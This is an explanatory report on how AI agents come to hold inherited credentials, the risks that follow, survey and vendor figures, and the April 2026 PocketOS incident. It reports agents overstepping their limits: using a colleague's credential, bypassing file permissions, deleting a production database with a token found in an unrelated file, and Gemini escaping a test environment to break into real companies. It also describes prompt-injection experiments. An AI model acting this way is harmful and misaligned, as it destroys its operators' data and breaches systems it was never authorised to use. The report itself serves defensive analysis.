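# How AI agents inherit credentials, and what happens when those credentials are stolen

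## What a credential is and how an agent comes to hold one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step approval from a person. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents by where they work: web agents operate a browser, coding agents work in a programmer's editor and files, and computer-use agents control the windows and buttons of ordinary applications. In all of these places, the agent encounters systems that check who is making a request before they respond. To pass the check, it needs a credential, which is anything that proves who is asking, such as a password, an API key, a session cookie or a private key.

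*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that most organisations run agents on shared API keys or on credentials made for people, instead of making a separate credential for the agent. An inherited credential here means one that somebody made for a person, a program or an earlier task, and that an agent uses because it has access to it. The agent acts with all the rights attached to that credential, however small its task.

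### Kinds of credential

An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a customer, whose software sends it with each request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program can send to another.) The service looks up the string, finds the account it belongs to, and applies that account's permissions. The software has to store the key to be able to send it. Credentials that software stores and presents, such as API keys and database passwords, are usually called secrets.

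A session cookie serves a similar purpose for a person using a browser. After the person logs in, the website sends the browser a string called a session identifier, which the browser returns with every later request so that the person does not have to log in again for each page. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard for cookies, suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier. While the cookie is valid, it stands in for the password and for any second check, such as a code from a phone, that the person passed at login.

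A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Microsoft calls its cloud version a service principal. On Google Cloud, a service account has no password, and nobody can log in to it through a browser. Google Cloud's documentation describes two ways a program can prove that it may use the account. It can obtain a short-lived token, which expires after an hour by default, or it can use a service account key, which is a private key kept in a file and never expires by default. Google Cloud's best practices guide also warns that service accounts tend to accumulate permissions as developers add features, and that people forget to remove the old permissions. Companies usually close an employee's account when the employee leaves, but this routine doesn't cover service accounts because they aren't tied to an employee.

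An OAuth grant is a user's approval that lets one application act in another on the user's behalf. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains it with a photo-printing service. Before OAuth, a customer who wanted prints of photos stored on another website had to give the printing service her password for that website. The printing service had to store the password and could do anything she could do until she changed it, which also locked out every other service she had given it to. Under OAuth, she logs in only with a server that the photo website trusts, and approves the request there. That server issues an access token to the printing service. The token is limited to certain actions and resources, called its scope, and usually has an expiry time. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the printing service can use to get new access tokens without asking her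 again.

Most of these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them, with no check that the presenter is their owner. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the part of the standard that covers bearer tokens, defines one as a token that anyone who has it can use in any way that anyone else who has it can. A request with a bearer token contains a line with the word "Bearer" followed by the string. The receiving server checks only that the string is valid, unexpired and sufficient for the request, so a copy works as well as the original. Encrypting the connection protects the token as it crosses the network but does not protect a copy stored in a file. Barth points out that signing or encrypting the contents of a cookie does not help either, because an attacker can move the whole cookie to another browser without understanding what is in it.

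The alternative is proof of possession, in which the client signs something with a private key and never sends the key itself. A Google service account key works this way, but anyone who copies the key file can produce valid signatures. In practice, a private key in an ordinary file is as exposed as a bearer token in the same file. It is safer only when it is kept in hardware or a separate service that does not release it.

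### Seven routes of inheritance

The name in the log matters a great deal after an incident, when somebody has to work out what happened. Computer security has long treated who has permission and who is responsible as one question. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, which still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and "thus the unit of accountability". An agent using an inherited credential usually acts as an existing principal and is not one itself.

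Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and that the program passes to any programs it starts. Developers often put API keys there to keep them out of the source code. If an agent can run commands, each command normally receives the variables too, whether it needs them or not. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) lists this as a standard way for agents in the cloud to inherit credentials, along with secrets that the hosting platform places in the agent's file system. The service that receives a request made with a key logs the key's owner. In a sample log entry from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the identity section gives an account number and the user name "Alice". It would look the same if an agent had sent the request with Alice's key.

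An agent can also find credentials in configuration files. A project folder may contain a settings file with a database password, a home directory may contain a cloud provider's credentials file, and a token that someone saved for a job months ago may still work. The agent has to open the file to get the credential, but coding agents open files routinely. The log again shows the account behind the credential. If the file contains a Google service account key, the log shows the service account, and according to Google Cloud there is no reliable way to tell who used the key.

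An agent can use a command-line tool that is already logged in without seeing the credential. A developer logs in once to the tool of a cloud provider or a code-hosting site, and the tool stores the login. When an agent running under the same account on the same computer types a command, the tool supplies the credential. Google Cloud's *Choose the best way to use and authenticate service accounts* recommends that developers run such tools under their own login instead of a service account key, partly because the audit logs then make it easier to see which user did what. This advice is sound if the user typed the command, but the log also shows the user when an agent typed it.

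An agent that uses the user's browser session has access to every website where the user is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the right cookie to each request. The website receives the same session identifier as when the user is clicking, so the user's account is the only identity it can record.

An OAuth grant is the only route in which someone has approved a particular application. It becomes inheritance when a user approves a connection to a mailbox for one purpose and the agent keeps using it for others. The service issued the token to a known application with a known user's approval, so it can log both, though services vary in how much they record. Even a full log entry would not show whether the user asked for the action or the agent decided on it. Delegated tokens, which are short-lived and issued to a specific agent acting for a specific user, are meant to close part of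 that gap.

An agent ends up on a shared service account when a team connects it to the account that its other programs already use. Google Cloud's audit logs record which service account made a change but not which application used the account, and Google gives this as a reason to create a separate account for each application. If an agent shares an account with four other programs, the log entry doesn't show which of the five made the change. The agent also gets permissions that the team added over the years for the other four.

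The least visible way for an agent to get a credential is through the identity of the machine it runs on. A cloud provider can attach a service account, or on AWS a role, to a virtual machine. Programs on that machine can then request a token from a local address called the metadata server. On Google Cloud, any code on the machine can do this by default, including a process running under an account with almost no local rights. The agent can therefore get a token without anyone giving it a key or storing one on the machine. Google's log shows the attached service account. An AWS log entry can also identify the machine. AWS's sample entry for a notebook instance, a hosted computer for data analysis, shows both the role and the instance's name, "test-2". Even when the log identifies the machine, an investigator still has to find out which program on it made the request.

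When someone uses a short-lived credential to act as a service account, most Google Cloud services log both the service account and the identity that created the credential. The agent appears in the log only if it has its own identity. If it used a developer's login to create the credential, the log contains the service account and the developer.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and ambient authority

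Three older ideas explain why this arrangement worries security engineers. The first is least privilege, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder that each program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the rule limits both the resources to which access is granted and the parties who receive it. A token for forty repositories grants access to too many resources when the task needs only one. Even a perfectly scoped token reaches too many parties if it is stored in an environment variable, because every program started from that environment receives it.

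The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler collected statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

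Hardy focused on how hard this was to repair. The compiler could not refuse all file names in the system directory, because some users had legitimate reasons to use files there, and a list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. He concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the system, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit its use. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

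An agent fits the description well because it has its operator's authority and reads web pages, emails and code comments written by people who lack that authority. Its position is worse than the compiler's in one respect. Tymshare's programmers knew which file name came from the user and which they had written into the compiler themselves, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and has to distinguish between them.

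Ambient authority made the compiler's error possible. Miller and colleagues define it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where a door opens by itself when someone entitled to enter walks up to it. Barth applies the term to cookies. The web address identifies what the request is for, and the browser adds the user's permission separately, so an attacker who can choose the address benefits from that permission.

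Goel uses the term more loosely, for any credential or network access that an agent picks up from its surroundings. The narrower definition is useful because it distinguishes among the seven routes. Browser sessions, logged-in tools and machine identities are ambient in the strict sense, since the agent names an action and the permission is applied automatically. So are environment variables that a tool reads automatically. But an agent that opens a configuration file, finds a token and puts it into a request has chosen which authority to use. Removing ambient authority would not have prevented that, but keeping the token out of the file or narrowing what it permits would have.

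### Three ways it goes wrong

An agent may misuse a credential by its own choice, without being attacked, when it misreads the task or meets an obstacle and uses a permission that its operator never meant for that purpose. An outsider may also steer the agent into misuse in place, where the agent uses its credential wrongly but the credential stays where it is. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Finally, someone may steal the credential, for instance with an infostealer (malware that copies passwords, cookies and tokens from a computer), and use it elsewhere.

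Shutting down the agent ends the first two kinds of misuse, though it doesn't undo the damage already done. It doesn't stop a thief, who no longer needs the agent and can use the credential until it is cancelled or expires. A thief's requests may come from an unfamiliar network address, which defenders can look for, whereas an agent that misuses its credential sends requests from the usual machine under the usual name. A single incident can also move from one category to another. If hidden instructions lead an agent to send its API key to a stranger, the attack begins as steering and becomes theft once the key has been sent.

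Goel ran a small experiment that bears on all three. He gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including ones for reading files, running commands and sending web requests, and ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards. In one scenario, the agent ran shell commands in 40% of runs, although the task needed only its file tools. In another, it followed instructions planted in a repository in 90% of runs. Secrets in environment variables became accessible in every run of the third scenario, and a script sent secrets out in every run of the fourth. Ten runs per scenario with one model are too few to establish precise rates. The two 100% results also depend heavily on the set-up, since a command that inherits a secret has access to it however carefully the model reasons. The 40% result is perhaps more informative, because that scenario involved no attacker.

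### Reach

How much damage any of these failures can do depends on what the credential gives access to, directly or indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder define a domain as the set of objects that a principal can currently access directly. For an inherited credential, that set can understate the potential damage, because the objects in it may contain further credentials. A credential's reach is everything its holder can access, including through those further credentials.

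The calculation is a closure, a set that one enlarges by the same rule until the rule adds nothing more. Start with the credentials held, *C*₀. Let *open*(*C*) be all the resources that a set of credentials *C* opens, and let *found*(*R*) be all the credentials that a holder can obtain from a set of resources *R*. Each round adds what the previous round uncovered:

*C*ₙ₊₁ = *C*ₙ ∪ *found*(*open*(*C*ₙ))

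The process ends when a round adds no new credential, and the reach is then *open*(*C*ₙ). It always ends, because credentials are only added and there are finitely many.

An agent can obtain a credential without reading a key in a file. On Google Cloud, one service account may have permission to act as another in a different project, which may have permission to act as a third. Anyone who holds the first account can follow the chain from project to project without finding a stored secret. Goel describes a related case in the automated pipelines that test and deploy software. An agent confined to a container with few rights can start a pipeline that runs with production credentials. If it can also edit the pipeline's scripts, it can reach those credentials.

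In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in one code repository. The agent inherits the developer's token, which gives access to 40 repositories. One of them contains a cloud key that somebody saved there by mistake. That key gives access to 12 storage areas and 2 databases. One of the storage areas contains a backup file with a key that gives access only to the company's mailing service.

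The first round gives 40 resources and uncovers the cloud key. The second adds 14 resources, for a total of 54, and uncovers the mailing key. The third adds the mailing service, for a total of 55, and uncovers no new keys, so the calculation stops. The agent's reach is 55 resources, but the task needed access to 1. The table compares this reach with the reach under three changes the company might make.

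| Starting position (invented numbers) | Credentials in the end | Resources in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Token for 40 repositories, one containing the cloud key | 3 | 55 |
| Same token, after someone deletes and cancels the cloud key | 1 | 40 |
| Token for the one repository needed, which contains no key | 1 | 1 |
| Token for the one repository needed, which contains the cloud key | 3 | 16 |

Limiting the token to one repository reduces its reach to exactly what the task needs, as long as that repository contains no other credentials. If the bug is in the repository with the cloud key, the limited token still leads to 16 resources. Counting resources treats them all alike, though one customer database may well matter more than 39 repositories. The count is also an upper limit on what a holder could do, since an agent that never opens the file with the cloud key will never use the key.

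In practice, *C*₀ is the hardest part to get right, because it has to include every credential the agent can get at, and operators tend to think only of the one they gave it. Suppose the developer issues the limited token but leaves a command-line tool logged in on the same computer, and that login has access to all 40 repositories. The login also belongs in *C*₀, which brings the agent's reach back to 55.

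## How often agents run on existing keys

Otsuka and colleagues state that most organisations run agents on shared keys or on people's credentials. This is hard to check because most of the evidence is inside company networks. The firms with access to it are mainly security vendors, which see only their own customers and sell products for the problem they are measuring. Academic researchers work mostly from public material, such as source code and servers that answer requests from the internet. Surveys are weaker evidence than vendor data or public material because they record what employees believe their company does.

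### Public code and servers

Much of the public evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. For example, a developer who wants an agent to work with a database runs an MCP server, a program that passes the agent's requests to the database. The server usually needs a credential, so the credentials that servers require are indirect evidence of which credentials agents use.

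*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is a study of open-source MCP servers done for Astrix, a company that sells short-lived credentials for agents. Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README file, which contains instructions for users. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which left roughly 3,600 servers. Of these, 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived and which users create for their own accounts. Only 8.5% used OAuth. The model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4%, and the remaining 12% or so needed none. Among the servers whose credentials it could classify, about 86% used API keys or personal access tokens.

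Skverer also found that 79% of the API keys came from environment variables, but those keys were not necessarily stored unprotected on a disk. Astrix's own free tool fetches a key from a secure vault and passes it to the server in an environment variable, so you can't tell from a README file where a company keeps the original. The academic paper *Agent Authenticator* (2026) quotes the Astrix percentages and does not include a second count.

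Two academic groups tested live servers and found different rates of OAuth use. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% required no credential, 29% required a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers and found that 34, or about 8%, used OAuth. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which servers a researcher finds.

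Neither result confirms or contradicts Astrix's, because the two groups measured how a client logs in to the MCP server, while Astrix looked mainly at the credential the server presents to the service behind it. A server that requires no login may still hold a powerful key, and anyone who connects can then use the access it provides. Most of the open servers Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records.

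In its 2026 report on public GitHub, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, where users list the servers their agent may use. It verified that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were still valid. The company did not compare this count with the number of files without secrets, so the count does not show what share of files contain them. In an earlier scan of repositories from an unofficial registry of MCP servers, GitGuardian found at least one secret in 202 repositories, 5.2% of those it scanned. Both scans cover only published files. Private configuration files may well contain keys more often, because some servers do not start without one.

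Agents can also be extended with skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on a marketplace on 12 February 2026. They searched the sample for suspicious code and text, then ran the skills they flagged in a sealed environment with fake credentials. They found that 520 skills, or 3.1%, exposed credentials, most often because a script printed a key as debugging output and the agent's software passed that output to the model. Far more skills inherit credentials than expose them, because in many skill systems every skill that runs on the user's computer can read the environment variables and credential files there.

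### What Okta counted

Okta, which sells login and identity services, published a breakdown of connection methods in an article on its website, *Securing agentic AI* (Leung, 2025). The breakdown covers only the methods "used to connect security applications to Microsoft Copilot": 75% static API keys, 20% usernames and passwords, and 5% OAuth.

The numbers come from a report that Okta had published six weeks earlier, on 30 June 2025. In it, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025, *Threat Research*) looked at plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. Each plugin has a manifest, a file that describes what an outside product can do for the assistant and how the assistant logs in to it. The researchers read the manifests that third parties had published on GitHub and found that 75% supported API keys, but they did not state how many they read.

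The 75% therefore describes the login methods that makers of security products offered in one plugin system in mid-2025, not a share of agents or even of the customers who installed the plugins. The June report itself switches from "support" to "use" when it discusses the OAuth plugins, and the later article extended that mistake.

### Inside companies' systems

Token Security, which sells software that finds agents and controls their access, based *The Agentic Pulse* on data from its customers' systems. The report doesn't give the number of customers or the dates of collection. In its data, 68.6% of agents were local agents, such as coding agents on an employee's computer, which use the employee's own credentials. This is probably the closest any of these figures comes to a direct measure of inheritance. Agents that run as background services in the cloud have their own identities because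 there is no employee whose login they could use.

The company's better-known figures concern what it calls agentic chatbots, which are chat assistants connected to company systems, such as a custom version of ChatGPT linked to a sales database. These chatbots relied on hard-coded credentials, written directly into their settings, for 51% of their external actions. Since this is a share of actions, a few chatbots with many connections could change it considerably. Nobody had used 65.4% of the chatbots since their creation, yet their access was still live.

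Arrakis Security, another vendor, found a similar pattern in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks and found that 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days. This figure overstates how many were abandoned, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report is idle for more than 60 days between runs. The 44% that had not run for 180 days is a better guide. Arrakis also found that 19% of agents had non-expiring keys or tokens embedded in their settings.

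A dormant agent is a risk even if nobody steals its key. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request to a web address, because nothing checked who sent it. The agent would then run with whatever credentials and connections it still had.

### What employees report

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that 40% of the developers in a survey grant agents persistent access to systems or credentials, meaning access that nobody revokes when the task ends. 1Password commissioned the online survey, which ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers or engineers. 1Password sells password and secret storage, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* notes that the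 company is building a service that issues credentials to agents, so it has a direct interest in this result.

A random sample of about 500 developers would have a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, but people who answer online surveys are not a random sample. Persistent access also differs from inherited access, since an agent may have a permanent account of its own or use a developer's login for ten minutes.

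A survey described by Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, bears more directly on inheritance. In it, 43% of organisations said they use shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity. More than half said their agents use workload identities, which belong to a running program, so many organisations evidently use more than one of these arrangements. But 68% also said they could not very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, which casts doubt on how well they know which accounts their agents use.

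### Why inheritance is the default

Using an existing key is quicker than arranging a new one. Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that a hard-coded key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. The person setting up a chatbot is often not an engineer, and may know about passwords and API keys but not OAuth. A coding agent on a developer's computer needs even less setup because it can use the developer's logins from the start. Employers add to the pressure to use agents. In 1Password's survey, 65% of developers said their company expects or encourages them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so.

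Agents sometimes use existing keys because the service offers no alternative. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services do not support OAuth, so MCP tools have to ask users for long-term API keys. Winterford and colleagues explain the Copilot plugins' use of keys the same way. The makers of the security products had not updated their login methods just for one AI tool. Even with OAuth, an agent's access can be broad. The remote MCP servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed gave an agent access to everything its user could access. With the software company Atlassian's server, for instance, an administrator could not let agents edit wiki pages without also letting them change project tickets.

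Broad keys remain in use even where a service offers narrow ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. GitHub also issues tokens limited to a single repository, but the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires write permission. The user has to change the permissions for each task or grant broad ones once. Asking for approval at each step is a weak safeguard if people agree to nearly everything, and the paper cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

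Old access also stays in place because it is often unclear who should remove it. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, says that nobody removes anything when an agent falls out of use, since in most companies nobody owns it. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 found that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about, though Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. 1Password asked who is held accountable in practice for what agents do. Only 24% of respondents named the leadership of the team or department, which was the most common answer, and 19% named the person using the agent.

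### How much of the access agents misuse

These figures show how agents get access and how long they keep it, but provide very little evidence of how often agents misuse it. The closest vendor data comes from 1Password's survey, in which 33% of developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident because of non-human identities with too many permissions. Non-human identities include ordinary service accounts and API keys, so these incidents may not have involved agents. The scans also count credentials without measuring how much access each one gives.

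Excessive access can exist for a long time without causing harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off the approval step for their coding agents, on machines with credentials that reached production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Each was a temporary table that the developer had just made and meant to rebuild, and the company lost no data. However, no control would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a security firm, Bluebear, and present the case as an illustration, not as an estimate of how common the situation is.

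*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) provides one of the few measured rates of agents using a colleague's credential. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway, and had another language model continue it by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. In these continuations, the user asked the agent to publish its work, the agent's own credential failed, and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Each of the three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often.

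The rate among agents that found the credential must be higher, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. The situation was also contrived, so the result does not show how often agents face such a choice in ordinary use. When the obstacle was a write-protected file instead of a failed login, the same models bypassed it in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, which suggests that they are more cautious about using other people's credentials than about bypassing file permissions. Even so, in one session DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that switching accounts might be risky, then switched to the colleague's account and submitted the work under her name. When the simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could withdraw the submission or should leave it to him, the agent used her account again to withdraw it.

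## PocketOS: an agent uses a token it was never given

Lim and Neo's tests simulated both the failed login and the colleague's credential. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS faced a similar choice with a real credential. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. The agent found a token that the company had saved for another purpose and used it to delete the production database, the live one that customers depend on. No outsider steered the agent with hidden instructions, and nobody stole the token.

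### The deletion

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on the social network X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Crane writes that the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane does not explain which credentials failed to match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

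The agent needed a Railway API token to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single web request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. Deleting the volume, which held production data, also deleted its backups. The most recent backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

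Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

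### The date and the evidence

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Some accounts give 25 April, which is the date of Crane's post according to Cape Argus (2026). In the post, Crane says the deletion happened the previous afternoon, and that a Railway announcement of 23 April came the day before it.

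Railway has confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway could check this against its own systems and had good reason to correct Crane where he was wrong. The staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file and the nine seconds rest on Crane's account. Early news reports, such as heise's *AI agent deletes data*, retell his post without adding independent evidence.

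The evidence for the agent's reasons is weaker. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details the chatbot supplied, and Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, rejects the idea that an agent can confess to anything. A language model asked to explain an earlier action generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and that explanation may not match what caused the action.

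In its explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken a system rule, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of source code. The rule does not mention databases or web requests, so the agent extended it to this case only afterwards. Its remark that staging and production might share a volume identifier has more support. In code from an earlier Railway post, Abdelwahab looks up stored data by volume and environment together, which suggests that one volume can have a separate copy in each environment. The agent's request named only the volume, which could explain how an attempt to delete staging data reached production, although neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed this.

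### What the token permitted

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach its services. Crane writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. He also claims that every Railway token has unlimited access, because tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource.

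Abdelwahab's description of the system contradicts part of this. An account token covers everything in a customer's account, a workspace token covers one team's area, and a project token covers a single project and can be limited to one environment. Railway also offers OAuth grants with finer permissions for outside applications. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

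However, the workspace and project tokens limit where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any ordinary token limited to certain operations, such as changing domains. Crane therefore seems to have been wrong about environments and resources but right about operations. A project token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if the domains belonged to the live service, the narrowest token that could manage them would have covered production, and would probably have let the agent delete the volume too.

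The agent was working on a staging task, but the token gave it access to the entire Railway account. Because the token was a bearer credential, Railway's server treated the agent's request like one from a deployment script.

### Recovery and repairs

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, but PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) describes the recovery as the restoration of a more recent backup. If so, the last changes before the deletion may be missing.

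The two companies also disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and argues that copies stored with the original are not really backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups in Railway's system and made them look unavailable to the customer. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site for every customer, but he doesn't specify which copy Railway used for PocketOS. Even if the data was safe throughout, PocketOS couldn't have known that during the weekend.

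When a user deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website for managing services, the deletion already took effect only after 48 hours and the user could undo it. The API had no such delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same delay for deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. The company also promised to make each token's level of access clearer.

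Some of Railway's other safeguards apply only when an agent uses the company's command-line tool or its MCP server. According to Railway's documentation, the tool's command for deleting files from a volume does not run when an AI agent invokes it. Abdelwahab recommends the MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent cannot go rogue when using it. The PocketOS agent used neither and sent its request directly to the API. An agent that finds a long-lived token on a disk can still do that.

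### What had to go wrong together

PocketOS lost its data for a weekend only because several conditions held at once. The table shows the likely effect of changing each one while keeping the others the same.

| Condition | Likely result if it had been different |
|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a way to fix the mismatch | The agent asks the user or tries something reversible, and the database survives |
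| The agent could send the request without a person's approval | A person has a chance to stop it, but has to notice what the command does |
| A file that the agent could read contained a working Railway token | The agent gets no further, unless it finds another working login on the machine |
| The token covered production | Railway refuses the request |
| Railway's API deleted volumes immediately | PocketOS undoes the deletion within 48 hours |
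| PocketOS had no recent backup of its own elsewhere | The company restores recent data itself and loses hours of records, not months |

The 48-hour delay is the most dependable of these changes because it works even if the agent, the user and the token's restrictions all fail. But it only protects against deletion. If the agent had used the same token to copy customer records to the wrong place, the delay would not have let PocketOS undo that. A narrower token, or no token in the file, would have protected against both deletion and copying.

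Crane's first demand is a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete. Approval by text message might qualify if the agent has no access to the phone. He also lists typing the volume's name, which would slow a person down but is easy for an agent that has just looked the name up.

### The dispute over responsibility

Many readers of Crane's post blamed PocketOS. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that the agent had guessed wrong with root access, and asked why anyone would give an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. Alvim accuses Crane of blaming software for his own decisions. On Railway's forum, a participant in a thread started by the customer sungkhum suggested that others should be fine if they did not leave a production API key "in a random file".

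The best argument for this side is that only PocketOS could see the whole setup. Railway did not know that an agent was working where the token was stored, and neither Cursor nor Anthropic knew the token was there. PocketOS was also the only party that could have kept a recent copy of its data with another provider, and Railway's documentation had warned about the backups. Crane accepts part of this. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he wrote in a reply that PC Gamer quotes. But he compares himself to a driver who paid for airbags that turned out not to exist, and who is not to blame for their absence just because he had an accident.

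The strongest criticisms of Railway are those that its own account supports. Railway considered deleting a volume dangerous enough to need a 48-hour delay, but applied the delay only to the route that people normally use. It also made the broadest token the easiest to create. Customers can avoid these risks only if they know about them, whereas Railway could remove immediate deletion for every customer with one change, and did so within about a week. Railway's defence is that its API behaved as customers expected. Deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out valid requests without asking for confirmation.

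Neither argument explains why the agent deleted anything. A contractor who found a colleague's key in an unrelated folder would not normally assume they were allowed to use it, and would not be excused because it worked. Crane points out that he was using Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules, and that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. He also cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent kept running commands after a user told it not to run anything. In his view, rules in a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) are only advice, and the token system and the API must enforce them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

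PocketOS made a mistake by storing the token, but it was an ordinary one, and a remedy that depends on every customer avoiding it will eventually fail. Crane's point about system prompts suggests that companies cannot rely on agents to follow their rules either, so they have to assume that an agent will sometimes use whatever credential it finds. The platform's design therefore matters most for preventing another loss like this, even though PocketOS and the agent contributed at least as much to the original one.

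### Gemini and the keys in public repositories

Some companies leave working keys in far more exposed places than a developer's computer, and agents have used those too. In May 2026, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for their developers, asked Google's Gemini to obtain information from a fictional company. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that a real company had the same name, and that a configuration error gave Gemini access to the internet. In one run, Gemini got into the real company's service by working out a password.

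In two other runs, Gemini searched the web for the company's name. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, it found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, which it used to enter their systems.

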